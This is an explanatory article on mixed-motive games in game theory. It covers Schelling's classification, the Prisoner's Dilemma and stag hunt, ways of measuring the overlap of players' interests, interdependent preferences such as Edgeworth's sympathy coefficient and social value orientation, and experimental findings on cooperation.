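# Interdependent preferences and mutual dependence in games with partly shared interests

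## What does it mean for players' interests to partly overlap?

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do. A firm setting its prices must consider its rivals' prices, and a driver who meets another on a narrow road must guess which of them will give way. In a few such situations the parties want exactly opposite things, as two chess players do, or exactly the same thing, like two people trying to find each other in a crowd. Most situations lie somewhere between. The economist Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 prize in economics, built much of his work on these mixed cases. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2005), in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, credited him with stressing that almost all decisions by several people mix common and conflicting interests.

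When players' interests partly overlap, two separate things can connect them. One player's actions may change what another gets, and a player may also care, kindly or spitefully, how another fares. Economists study both with the same payoff tables, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Games and equilibria

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, described a finite game as a set of players, each with a finite set of strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. With two players and two strategies each, all of this fits in a table. The table below shows a Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two arrested suspects who can each inform on the other. Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column at the same time. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

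| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is her best response either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. The table is symmetrical, so the same holds for Bob. They both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

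A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only her own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this dilemma. Nash (1950) set out the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. The proof allows for mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities and cares about the average payoff.

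*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives the basic reason for using equilibria as predictions. If everyone believed a forecast of play that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the players could not all go on believing it. This reasoning rules out many forecasts, but it does not help choose among several equilibria.

Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal when no other outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In the dilemma, (3, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5) are all Pareto optimal. Only the equilibrium is not, because both players prefer (3, 3) to it. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which individual incentives lead to a result that is worse for everyone than one they could reach together. Nash's 1951 paper includes a social dilemma among its worked examples, without a story. Each player gets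 1 if both take their first strategy and −1 if both take their second. If they differ, one gains 10 and the other loses 10. In the only equilibrium, each player gets −1.

### Games with more than one equilibrium

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare, which either can catch alone. If both hunt the stag, each gets a payoff of 4. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing.

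| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter does best by hunting stag if her partner hunts stag, since 4 beats 3, and by hunting hare if her partner hunts hare, since 3 beats 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria, but only the first is Pareto optimal. If she expects her partner to hunt stag with probability p, her expected payoff is 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is better only when p is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4 she is indifferent, so there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and expects a payoff of 3. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither hunter gains by letting down a partner who hunts stag, so if they fail to hunt stag together, it is because each doubts the other.

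Myerson imagines two islands whose inhabitants meet in pairs every day to play a game of this kind. In his version, two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive ones get 20 each. On one island everybody expects friendliness, on the other everybody expects aggression, and both expectations are self-fulfilling. The islanders are equally rational and want the same things, but anyone on the poor island who acted friendly would cut her own payoff from 20 to 0. Myerson therefore resists some economists' suggestion that theory should never predict an equilibrium when another one is better for everybody, because that rule would make economists overlook a real kind of social failure.

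In a meeting game, the players also disagree about which equilibrium is best. Ann and Bob want to meet but cannot get in touch. Ann prefers the café and Bob prefers the park, but both would rather meet at either place than miss each other.

| | Bob goes to the café | Bob goes to the park |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to the café** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann goes to the park** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at the café and meeting at the park are both Pareto-optimal equilibria, so Pareto optimality does not determine which one the players should choose. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite place with probability 2/3. They then meet with probability 4/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 that either would get by agreeing to meet at the other's favourite place.

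This problem does not arise in a two-person zero-sum game, where the payoffs in every cell add up to zero or another constant, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Nash showed that all equilibria of such a game give the players the same expected payoffs, and that if each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium. In the meeting game, if Ann follows the café equilibrium and Bob follows the park equilibrium, they miss each other. Nash classed games with this defect as unsolvable. One of his examples has the same structure as the meeting game, and he said of it only that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of the two meeting points. Games whose payoffs need not add up to a constant, so that players can gain or lose together, are called general-sum games.

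### Schelling's reclassification

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, considered the division into zero-sum and nonzero-sum games lopsided. It separates pure conflict from everything else but doesn't single out the opposite of pure conflict, a game in which the players win or lose together and rank all outcomes identically. He proposed treating pure conflict and pure common interest as two limits, with wars, strikes, price wars, traffic jams and disciplining one's own children between them.

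His scheme rests on a diagram that plots every possible outcome as a point, with Ann's payoff on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. In pure conflict the points lie on a falling line, since whatever is better for Ann is worse for Bob. In pure common interest they lie on a rising line. A game is mixed if at least one pair of points lies on a falling line and at least one pair lies on a rising line. The dilemma is mixed because the step from (1, 1) to (3, 3) rises while the step from (0, 5) to (5, 0) falls. In the meeting game, the step from (0, 0) to (2, 1) rises and the step from (1, 2) to (2, 1) falls. The stag hunt is also mixed, though less obviously, because both hunters like the joint stag best but disagree about who should be the one left with nothing.

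Schelling explained in a footnote that the lines have to be straight. Suppose three outcomes give Ann and Bob payoffs of (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10). They rank the outcomes in opposite orders, but both prefer the middle one to a fair coin toss between the extremes, which is worth only 5 to each, so they have room for a deal. Similarly, players who rank outcomes alike can disagree about gambles. If the payoffs are (0, 0), (2, 8) and (10, 10), Ann would give up the middle outcome for a coin toss between the best and the worst, and Bob would not. This reasoning assumes that payoffs are on a scale that measures attitudes to risk, so that a player always prefers the gamble with the higher average payoff.

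The diagram must also include the outcomes of everything the players could do to one another. Suppose a partner in a joint venture can threaten to wreck it unless he gets a bribe. The outcome with the bribe lies off the rising line, so a game that looked like one of pure common interest is actually mixed.

Schelling illustrated the whole range with a Sherlock Holmes scene that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used in their founding book on game theory (1944). Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, out of touch, and each must choose whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. With only two stations, the only equilibrium is for each man to toss a fair coin. In their own version, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave some escapes higher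 payoffs than others, and they concluded that Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London, as Scientific American recounts in *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*.

Now suppose both men win a prize if they get off at the same station, and the prize is the same at either one. Their interests coincide, so each has good reason to reveal his plans instead of hiding them. Suppose instead that they still win only if they get off together, but Holmes gets more at one station and Moriarty gets more at the other. This is the meeting game again, and Schelling treated it as the model for all bargaining because the two men need each other's agreement but disagree about its terms.

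Under each of these rules, each man has to guess what the other expects him to do. Schelling insisted that this is true even of players with purely common interests. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had dismissed that case as trivial in their 1957 textbook, arguing that such players amount to a single individual. Schelling described an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz in which they do not. Two teams of three played against each other by telephone, with no chance to agree on a code beforehand. All six telephones were on one line, so a player's opponents heard everything she told her teammates. The game was one of pure conflict between the teams and pure coordination within each team, and teammates found it a real problem to coordinate.

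Schelling had trouble naming the mixed case. He thought "variable-sum–variable-proportions" unwieldy and "imperfect-correlation game" dull, and he noticed that English has "partners" and "opponents" but no good word for people who are both. He settled on "bargaining game" or "mixed-motive game". By "mixed motive" he meant that a player's relation to the other player is ambivalent, part partnership and part competition, not that she is unsure what she wants. The name has lasted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* teaches the same threefold division to students of interacting AI systems, and places virtually all dealings between people in the mixed class.

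Schelling had thought the basic idea too elementary to need defending. In a 1980 preface, he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist of the 1930s who later became British defence minister. Strachey had always known that conflict could exist alongside common interest, but until he read the book he had assumed that the two could be separated. The dilemma shows why they often cannot. By defecting, Ann takes more for herself but also shrinks the total, from 6 to 5 if Bob cooperates and from 5 to 2 if he defects.

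### Affecting others and caring about them

Schelling used the term mutual dependence for what holds such players together, which is that each player's result depends on the other's action. Mutual dependence is a property of the payoff table and holds whatever the players feel, whereas interdependent preferences concern what the players want. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, presents interdependent preferences as an extension of rational choice theory in which a person's preferences also depend on the utility of others. In a simpler form, a person cares about the money or goods that others end up with.

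Interdependent preferences and mutual dependence can each exist without the other. In the dilemma, two selfish players affect each other's payoffs, but each cares only about their own. Ann and Bob, by contrast, are gardeners who tend separate plots. Each harvests 3 by working and 1 by resting, and neither can affect the other's plot. But Ann is fond of Bob and counts each unit of his harvest as worth half a unit of her own.

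| Ann's choice, Bob's choice | Dilemma: payoffs to Ann, Bob | Selfish Ann's utility | Gardens: harvests of Ann, Bob | Fond Ann's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate or work, cooperate or work | 3, 3 | 3 | 3, 3 | 4.5 |
| Cooperate or work, defect or rest | 0, 5 | 0 | 3, 1 | 3.5 |
| Defect or rest, cooperate or work | 5, 0 | 5 | 1, 3 | 2.5 |
| Defect or rest, defect or rest | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1.5 |

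In the dilemma, Bob's defection leaves Ann 3 worse off if she cooperates and 4 worse off if she defects, even though she does not care about him. In the gardens, Bob's idleness does not change Ann's harvest but still lowers her utility by 1.

However, her fondness does not affect what she does. Working beats resting by 2 whether or not she cares about Bob, because she cannot help or hurt him. Concern for others can change a person's choices only where her actions affect their results, so its effects on behaviour depend on the payoff table as much as on the strength of the feeling.

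### Two readings of a payoff

The numbers in a payoff table can stand for material payoffs or for utilities. A material payoff is what the game itself gives a player, such as money, points or a harvest. Utility is what a player tries to maximise, and it may include what others receive. Nash remarked in passing that payoffs "should be in utility units", but an experimenter can promise people money, not utility.

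The same table of material payoffs can therefore represent different games, depending on what the players value. If the numbers in the dilemma are dollars, and Ann and Bob each value the other's dollars exactly as much as their own, then mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each of them, a lone defection 5 to each, and mutual defection 2 to each. These points lie on a rising line, so a game that is mixed in dollars becomes one of pure common interest, and cooperation is the best response to either action. If instead each wants only to finish ahead, utility is one's own dollars minus the other's. Both players then get 0 if they act alike, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. These points lie on a falling line, so the same dollar payoffs produce a game of pure conflict.

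Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, made the same distinction in technical terms. He called the rules of an interaction and their material consequences a "game protocol", which becomes a game only when the players' preferences are added. He argued that experimenters usually specify the protocol carefully but assume the preferences, so their claims that people violated Nash equilibrium are usually premature.

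His example is a small version of the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another may refuse. The proposer can either split the sum equally, which the responder has to accept, or offer her 10% and keep 90%. If she rejects the 10%, both get nothing. If people care only about their own money, the responder will take the 10%, and a proposer who foresees this will offer it. In laboratory experiments, however, many proposers offer a sizeable share, and many responders turn down small ones. Early commentators took this as evidence against subgame perfection, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium that excludes threats a player would not carry out.

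Weibull replied that the prediction had rested on several assumptions. The responder had to prefer a little money to none and act on that preference. The proposer had to know all this, want the larger share and act accordingly. The assumption about the responder's preference is not generally true. The protocol can play out in three ways, which each player can rank in six orders without ties, so 36 different games fit the same rules and sums of money. If the responder would rather have nothing than accept 10%, and the proposer knows this and prefers half to nothing, the equal split is the equilibrium, and the behaviour that seemed to refute the theory would confirm it.

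The game theorist Ken Binmore maintained that the endless argument over the Prisoner's Dilemma came from "the simplest of misunderstandings". In *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Lehtinen (2011) accepts much of this claim, agreeing that every motive belongs in the payoffs before the analysis begins. If Ann cooperates out of concern for Bob, a table that leaves out her concern does not fully describe the game she was in. But Lehtinen rejects Binmore's further step of defining payoffs by what players choose. Ann picks a row without knowing Bob's column, so she never chooses directly among the four cells. An observer sees only the cell that was reached and cannot learn from it how she ranks the rest.

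Putting every motive into the utilities carries a risk, because an analyst who may adjust them after seeing the behaviour can accommodate any behaviour. In *Has game theory been refuted?*, Guala (2006) describes as mistaken both the view that the theory can fit any behaviour and the view that experiments on the dilemma and the ultimatum game refuted it long ago. Weibull advised investigating preferences directly. A hypothesis about them can be tested if it specifies beforehand how a player's utility depends on the material payoffs. But utility may depend on more than the final sums of money. Weibull cites an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues in which responders' willingness to reject an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered.

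## How can the overlap of interests be measured?

Schelling's diagram sorts games into pure conflict, pure common interest and everything in between, but it doesn't show whether one mixed game contains more conflict than another. Several measures allow this comparison, but they disagree about the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is mostly conflict by one measure and contains no conflict by another. All of them take the payoffs in the table as given, so when those payoffs are material, the measures leave out any concern players have for others.

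### Correlation

The simplest measure is the correlation between Ann's payoffs and Bob's, with each of the four cells as a data point. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one, so its extremes match Schelling's two limits.

In the dilemma, each player's payoffs average 2.25. Multiplying Ann's difference from that average by Bob's in each cell and adding the four products gives −10.25. The squares of either player's differences add up to 14.75, so the correlation is −10.25/14.75, or about −0.69. This suggests a game of conflict even though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because the two cells in which one player defects alone contribute −6.19 each and outweigh the other two.

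The correlation does not depend on which actions lead to which pair of payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation paid 1 each and mutual defection 3 each, while a lone defector still got 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The diagram would contain the same four points, so the correlation would still be −0.69. Defection would still be dominant, but there would be no dilemma because mutual defection would now pay both players more than mutual cooperation.

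But the correlation changes with payments that cannot affect anyone's choice. For example, a sponsor could pay each player 4 whenever the other defects.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 4, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

Ann has no influence over her payment, since it depends only on Bob's choice. Defecting still gains her 2 if Bob cooperates and 1 if he defects, and the same goes for Bob. But the correlation has risen from −0.69 to 0.64. It measures how closely the two players' payoffs would move together if both chose by tossing a coin, which no one expects them to do.

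### A shared part and an opposed part

Another approach splits the game into a shared part and an opposed part. If A is the table of Ann's payoffs and B the table of Bob's, the shared part gives both players (A+B)/2, their average payoff in each cell. The opposed part gives Ann (A−B)/2 and Bob the same amount with the sign reversed. The two parts add up to the original game. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, credit this split to Kalai and Kalai.

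| Ann's choice, Bob's choice | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the shared part alone, cooperating is dominant. It gains a player 0.5 if the other cooperates and 1.5 if the other defects. In the opposed part, defecting gains 2.5 either way. This gain is larger, so defecting in the full game yields the familiar net gains of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects.

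*A Note On Orthogonal Decomposition of Finite Games* (Li, Cheng and He, 2019) shows that the two parts are orthogonal. This means that the sums of squared payoffs for the two parts add up to the sum for the whole game, so each part has a share of the total. Once the average payoff of 2.25 is subtracted, the shared part accounts for 15% of the variation in the dilemma and the opposed part for 85%. The shared part's share minus the opposed part's is −0.69, which is again the correlation. The two are always equal when both players' payoffs vary by the same amount.

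The split therefore has the same weakness as the correlation. The sponsor's payments raise the shared part to 82% and lower the opposed part to 18%, and the shared part now favours defection as well. Yet the payments do not change what the players have reason to do.

### Separating incentives from the rest

In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) call two games strategically equivalent if each player's gain from switching actions is always the same in both. Adding to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on the others' actions does not change these gains, so the equilibria stay the same.

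To remove such amounts, they average Ann's payoffs for each of Bob's actions and subtract that average from each payoff. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 or 5, an average of 4. If he defects, she gets 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. These averages make up the nonstrategic part of the game. Subtracting them leaves Ann with −1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting when Bob cooperates, and −0.5 and 0.5 when he defects.

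They then turn the remainder into a map. Each cell is a point, and a line joins any two cells that differ only in one player's action. An arrow on the line points to the cell that player prefers, and a number shows how much she gains by moving there. In the dilemma, arrows of 2 lead from mutual cooperation to each cell with a lone defector, and arrows of 1 lead from those cells to mutual defection.

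A theorem about flows on networks shows that any such map can be split into a potential part and a harmonic part. In the potential part, each cell can be given a height so that every arrow equals the difference in height between its ends. In the harmonic part, the arrows form closed loops. For the dilemma, heights of 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 for each lone defection and 3 for mutual defection account for every arrow, so there is no harmonic part.

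| Ann's choice, Bob's choice | Potential part | Harmonic part | Nonstrategic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Cooperate, defect | −0.5, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 1, −0.5 | 0, 0 | 4, 0.5 |
| Defect, defect | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A game without a harmonic part is a potential game. It always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, because no player can gain by moving alone from the cell with the highest potential. By contrast, in the pure-conflict version of Holmes and Moriarty, one of the two always wants to change stations, and once he does, the other wants to change too, so the arrows form a cycle around the square. Candogan and colleagues prove that harmonic games almost never have an equilibrium without randomising, and that it is always an equilibrium in these games for every player to choose each action with equal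 probability.

For two players with equally many actions, their formula is similar to the split into a shared and an opposed part. The potential part is the average of the two players' remaining tables and the harmonic part is half their difference, but each also includes a correction that keeps nonstrategic amounts out. In the dilemma, half the difference between the remaining tables is 0.75 in Ann's favour when she defects alone. This difference arises only because Ann gains from her own defection while Bob forgoes the gain from his, so it isn't a sign of opposed interests. The correction is also 0.75, which makes the harmonic part zero for this outcome.

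The dilemma can therefore be 85% conflict on one measure and contain none on another. The harmonic measure defines conflict as incentives that keep players switching their choices, whereas the dilemma's incentives lead both players straight to defection. The harm comes from the nonstrategic part of the game, in which Bob's defection lowers Ann's payoff by 3.5 whatever she does. Candogan and colleagues show that changing this part alone can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes. The sponsor's payments do this here. With them, mutual defection gives each player 5 and is the only Pareto-optimal outcome as well as the only equilibrium.

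The decomposition therefore helps to predict which outcome the players will reach, but judging whether they will like that outcome also requires the nonstrategic part. The decomposition remains useful when the harmonic part is small but not zero, because the equilibria of the nearest potential game are then approximate equilibria of the actual game. However, the harmonic part is too coarse to measure conflict in the standard examples, since it is also zero in the stag hunt and the meeting game.

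Hwang and Rey-Bellet go further and divide the game into four parts. They keep the nonstrategic part and split the rest into a common-interest part, a zero-sum part and a part in which, with two players, each player's payoff depends only on their own action.

| Ann's choice, Bob's choice | Common interest | Zero-sum | Own action | Nonstrategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 | −0.75, −0.75 | 4, 4 |
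| Cooperate, defect | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 | −0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 | 0.75, −0.75 | 4, 0.5 |
| Defect, defect | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The incentive to defect comes from the own-action part, where defecting beats cooperating by 1.5 whatever the other player does. The small common-interest part slightly rewards the players for acting differently from each other, so the gain from defecting is larger against a cooperator than against a defector. The paper's own example, a symmetric game with three actions, contains all four parts: a reward for matching the other player, a round of rock-paper-scissors, a bonus for playing the first action, and a nonstrategic remainder.

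They call the own-action part a "zero-sum equivalent potential game". It becomes a game of pure common interest if the other player's original payoff is added to each player's own, and a game of pure conflict if it is subtracted. Neither change affects any incentive, because the amount depends only on the other player's action. The players' incentives therefore do not determine whether the temptation in the dilemma counts as conflict.

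### Who controls a player's payoff?

In their 1978 book on interdependence theory, the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut came to a similar division by asking who controls what a person gets. Some of the variation in Ann's payoff comes from her own action, some from Bob's, and some from the combination of the two.

Averaged over Bob's actions, Ann gets 1.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so her own control is 1.5. Averaged over her own actions, she gets 4 when Bob cooperates and 0.5 when he defects, so Bob's control over her payoff is 3.5. She averages 2 when they act alike and 2.5 when they act differently, so joint control is 0.5. Own control matches Hwang and Rey-Bellet's own-action part, joint control matches their common-interest and zero-sum parts together, and the partner's control is the variation in the nonstrategic part. Game theorists can discard the nonstrategic part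 when they look for equilibria, but it is the most important part for measuring how much Ann depends on Bob.

In the dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1.5 on average and gives the other player 3.5. If both cooperate, each ends up 2 better off than if neither does.

The three effects also explain the correlation. In any symmetric two-by-two game in which cooperating costs the cooperator and benefits the other, it equals

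(joint² − 2 × own × partner's) / (own² + partner's² + joint²),

which here is (0.25 − 10.5)/14.75, or −0.69 once more. In a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner's effect is always larger than one's own, since otherwise mutual cooperation would not beat mutual defection. One's own effect is always larger than the joint one, since otherwise defection would not be dominant. The negative term therefore always wins. Every symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma has a negative correlation, however much the players could gain by cooperating.

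Kelley and Thibaut also held that people transform their payoffs before acting on them, but their description of situations does not depend on that idea. *Navigating Interdependent Social Situations*, by Molho and Balliet, lists the four dimensions that description uses. The degree of interdependence is how much each person's results depend on the other. Covariation of interests ranges from complete correspondence to complete conflict. The basis of interdependence is whether people do well by adjusting to each other's actions, as in the stag hunt, or depend on what the other gives or withholds, as they mostly do in the prisoner's dilemma. Asymmetry of dependence concerns power, since one person may control the other's results without being controlled in return.

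Kelley and Thibaut's index of correspondence measures covariation of interests on a scale from −1 to 1. One way to compute such an index is to divide twice the covariance of the two players' payoffs by the sum of their variances. In this form, it equals the fraction of the variation that is in the shared part minus the fraction in the opposed part. It is −0.69 for the dilemma and differs from the correlation only when one player's payoffs vary more than the other's. If all of Bob's payoffs were ten times as large, the correlation would not change, but the index would move to −0.14, because almost all of the variation would then be in Bob's payoffs. Using the index therefore means assuming that Ann's and Bob's units can be compared, which is reasonable for dollars but doubtful for utilities.

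Behaviour does vary along these dimensions. Molho and Balliet cite experiments in which people cooperated more in coordination games than in social dilemmas, and contributed more to a public good when their interests conflicted less. In most such experiments, however, the participants knew the payoffs. Outside the laboratory they have to be inferred, and Molho and Balliet report that people often see the same situation very differently. A measure computed from the true payoffs may therefore predict behaviour poorly.

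### How many games are mixed?

One can list all possible games and count how many have mixed motives, rather than scoring a single game. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) states that 80.6% of two-player games have mixed motives. It cites a taxonomy that Goforth and Robinson published in 2005 as a "periodic table" of games, and a survey that used the taxonomy, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020).

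That taxonomy covers only two-player games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes from best to worst without ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which gives 576 tables, but relabelling a player's two actions does not make a new game, so only 144 are distinct. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer listed these games in 1966, but counted 78 because they also treated two games as the same if they differed only in which player was Ann and which was Bob. Allowing ties raises the total from 144 to 1,413, or from 78 to 726 by Rapoport and Guyer's method of counting, according to *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023).

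The number of mixed games among the 144 depends on which outcomes one compares. Schelling compared all pairs, and by his definition the players rank the outcomes identically in 6 games and in opposite orders in another 6, which leaves 132 mixed games, or 92%. If one compares only pairs of outcomes that a single player can move between, which excludes the diagonal pairs, 14 games are pure common interest, 14 are pure conflict and 116 are mixed. That is 80.6% of the games, so the published figure probably comes from this narrower comparison.

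If so, the Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the 14 games of pure conflict, because whenever one player gains by changing move alone, the other loses. Going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation helps both, but it is a diagonal step, which requires both players to change their moves. The count is a weak basis for saying how common mixed-motive games are, because it leaves the best-known one out of the mixed class.

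Rapoport and Guyer instead called a game "no-conflict" if both players had the same favourite outcome, as *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) explains. By this definition, 21 of their 78 games are no-conflict games and the other 57, or 73%, are conflict games. The stag hunt is a no-conflict game, although hunters who doubt each other can still end up hunting hares.

These percentages don't measure how often people meet each kind of game, because every ranking counts once whether or not it ever occurs. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare in the real world. Their better argument for this, compared with the count, is that when there is a third player, at least two of the three can usually gain by cooperating. They wanted to show that machine-learning researchers had concentrated too much on zero-sum games such as chess and Go.

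Rankings also leave out the size of the payoffs. A dilemma that gives 5 to a lone defector, 4.9 each for mutual cooperation, 0.1 each for mutual defection and nothing to a lone cooperator is of the same type as one with 5, 3, 1 and 0. But in the first, each player gains 4.8 if both cooperate instead of defecting, and gives up only 0.1 by not defecting. Molho and Balliet make this objection to ordinal taxonomies in general. Rankings are enough to find any equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and to tell whether another outcome is better for both, but they do not show how strong a temptation is or how much is at stake.

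### What a single number leaves out

To predict how a game will go, people usually want to know how far the players' interests conflict, how much they could gain by cooperating and how strongly each is tempted to defect. These can vary separately. In the table below, hunting hare counts as defecting in the stag hunt.

| Game | Correlation | Gain from defecting if the other cooperates / defects | Each player's gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection |
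|---|---|---|---|
| Example dilemma | −0.69 | 2 / 1 | 2 |
| Same dilemma with the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection swapped | −0.69 | 4 / 3 | −2 |
| Example dilemma with the sponsor's payments | 0.64 | 2 / 1 | −2 |
| Stag hunt | 0 | −1 / 3 | 1 |

The first two games have the same correlation, but cooperation helps both players in one and hurts both in the other. The sponsor's payments reverse both the sign of the correlation and the value of cooperating, but they don't change the temptation. In the stag hunt the correlation is zero, halfway between pure conflict and pure common interest. That number doesn't show that the game has two equilibria, or that which one the hunters reach depends on their expectations.

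A single number is still enough for a narrower question. The selfishness level and the self-interest level measure how large a stake in each other's payoffs players would need for cooperation to become stable. A full description of a symmetric two-by-two game requires three numbers besides the average payoff, such as Kelley and Thibaut's own, partner's and joint control, with their signs. In the dilemma, the player's loss from cooperating is 1.5 and the other player's gain is 3.5, and a player who cares about the other will weigh that loss against that gain.

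## In what ways do people's preferences depend on others' outcomes?

The simplest model of a player who cares about another adds a fraction of the other's payoff to her own. The Irish economist Francis Edgeworth proposed it in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). If Ann's material payoff is x and Bob's is y, her utility is

x + r × y,

where the weight r is the value she puts on one unit of his payoff relative to one unit of her own. Edgeworth called it a coefficient of effective sympathy. He allowed for every degree between the pure egoist, whose weight is 0, and the pure utilitarian, whose weight is 1. With a weight of 0.25, Ann will give up a dollar if that brings Bob more than four. A negative weight represents spite. In this model, Ann cares about what Bob gets rather than how happy he is, which might in turn depend on her.

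Kelley and Thibaut used a broader version of the idea. They called the payoffs set by the situation alone the "given" table. People transform these payoffs according to what they want for themselves and for others, and then act on the resulting "effective" table. A person might want to maximise the total payoff (r = 1), maximise her lead over the other person (r = −1), or minimise the difference between their payoffs. No fixed weight can represent the last of these goals. The table below shows the stag hunt when each hunter wants to maximise their lead over the other.

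| Ann's choice, Bob's choice | Given payoffs | Effective payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 3 | −3, 3 |
| Hare, stag | 3, 0 | 3, −3 |
| Hare, hare | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the given table, hunting stag together is an equilibrium. In the effective table, hunting hare gains a player 3 whatever the other does, so these hunters will not catch a stag even if each is sure the other would help.

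Psychologists call a person's habitual way of transforming payoffs her social value orientation, and they measure it with choices that affect only her and a stranger. One item of a widely used test has three options: 480 points for herself and 80 for the other, 540 for herself and 280 for the other, or 480 each. Competitive people choose the first, which gives them the largest lead. Individualists choose the second, and cooperative people choose the third. Another test offers pairs of payoffs arranged around a circle. A person who puts weight r on the other's payoff does best at the angle whose tangent is r, which is 45° for a cooperator, 0° for an individualist and −45° for a competitor. An altruist here cares only about the other's payoff and chooses the point at 90°.

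These orientations predict behaviour moderately well. A 2009 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Craig Parks and Jeff Joireman found a correlation of about 0.3 between orientation and cooperation in social dilemmas. Molho and Balliet add that knowing how much a partner cares about others helps to predict their behaviour when interests conflict, but matters less when interests coincide, because even a selfish partner then has reason to help.

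In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) object that such tests cannot detect a dislike of inequality. In the item above, 480 each is both the most equal option and the one with the largest total. They also point out that a fixed weight cannot describe people who give money to a stranger in one experiment and pay to reduce a stranger's money in another.

### What people do in the standard experiments

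In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money between herself and a stranger who has no say. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28% of the sum. In the ultimatum game, where the stranger can refuse the offer, a 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the average offer was 40% of the sum and that responders rejected 16% of offers.

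In a linear public-goods game, each member of a group divides some tokens between a private account and a common pool, and the experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it equally. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each token in the pool returns 0.4 to its contributor and 1.6 to the group. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy for anyone who cares only about their own earnings. In Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis, players contributed about 38% of their tokens on average. In David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, people cooperated about 47% of the time, though he included repeated games, in which selfish players can also have reason to cooperate.

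Fehr and Charness report that many of these departures from money-making persist at stakes of up to $10,000.

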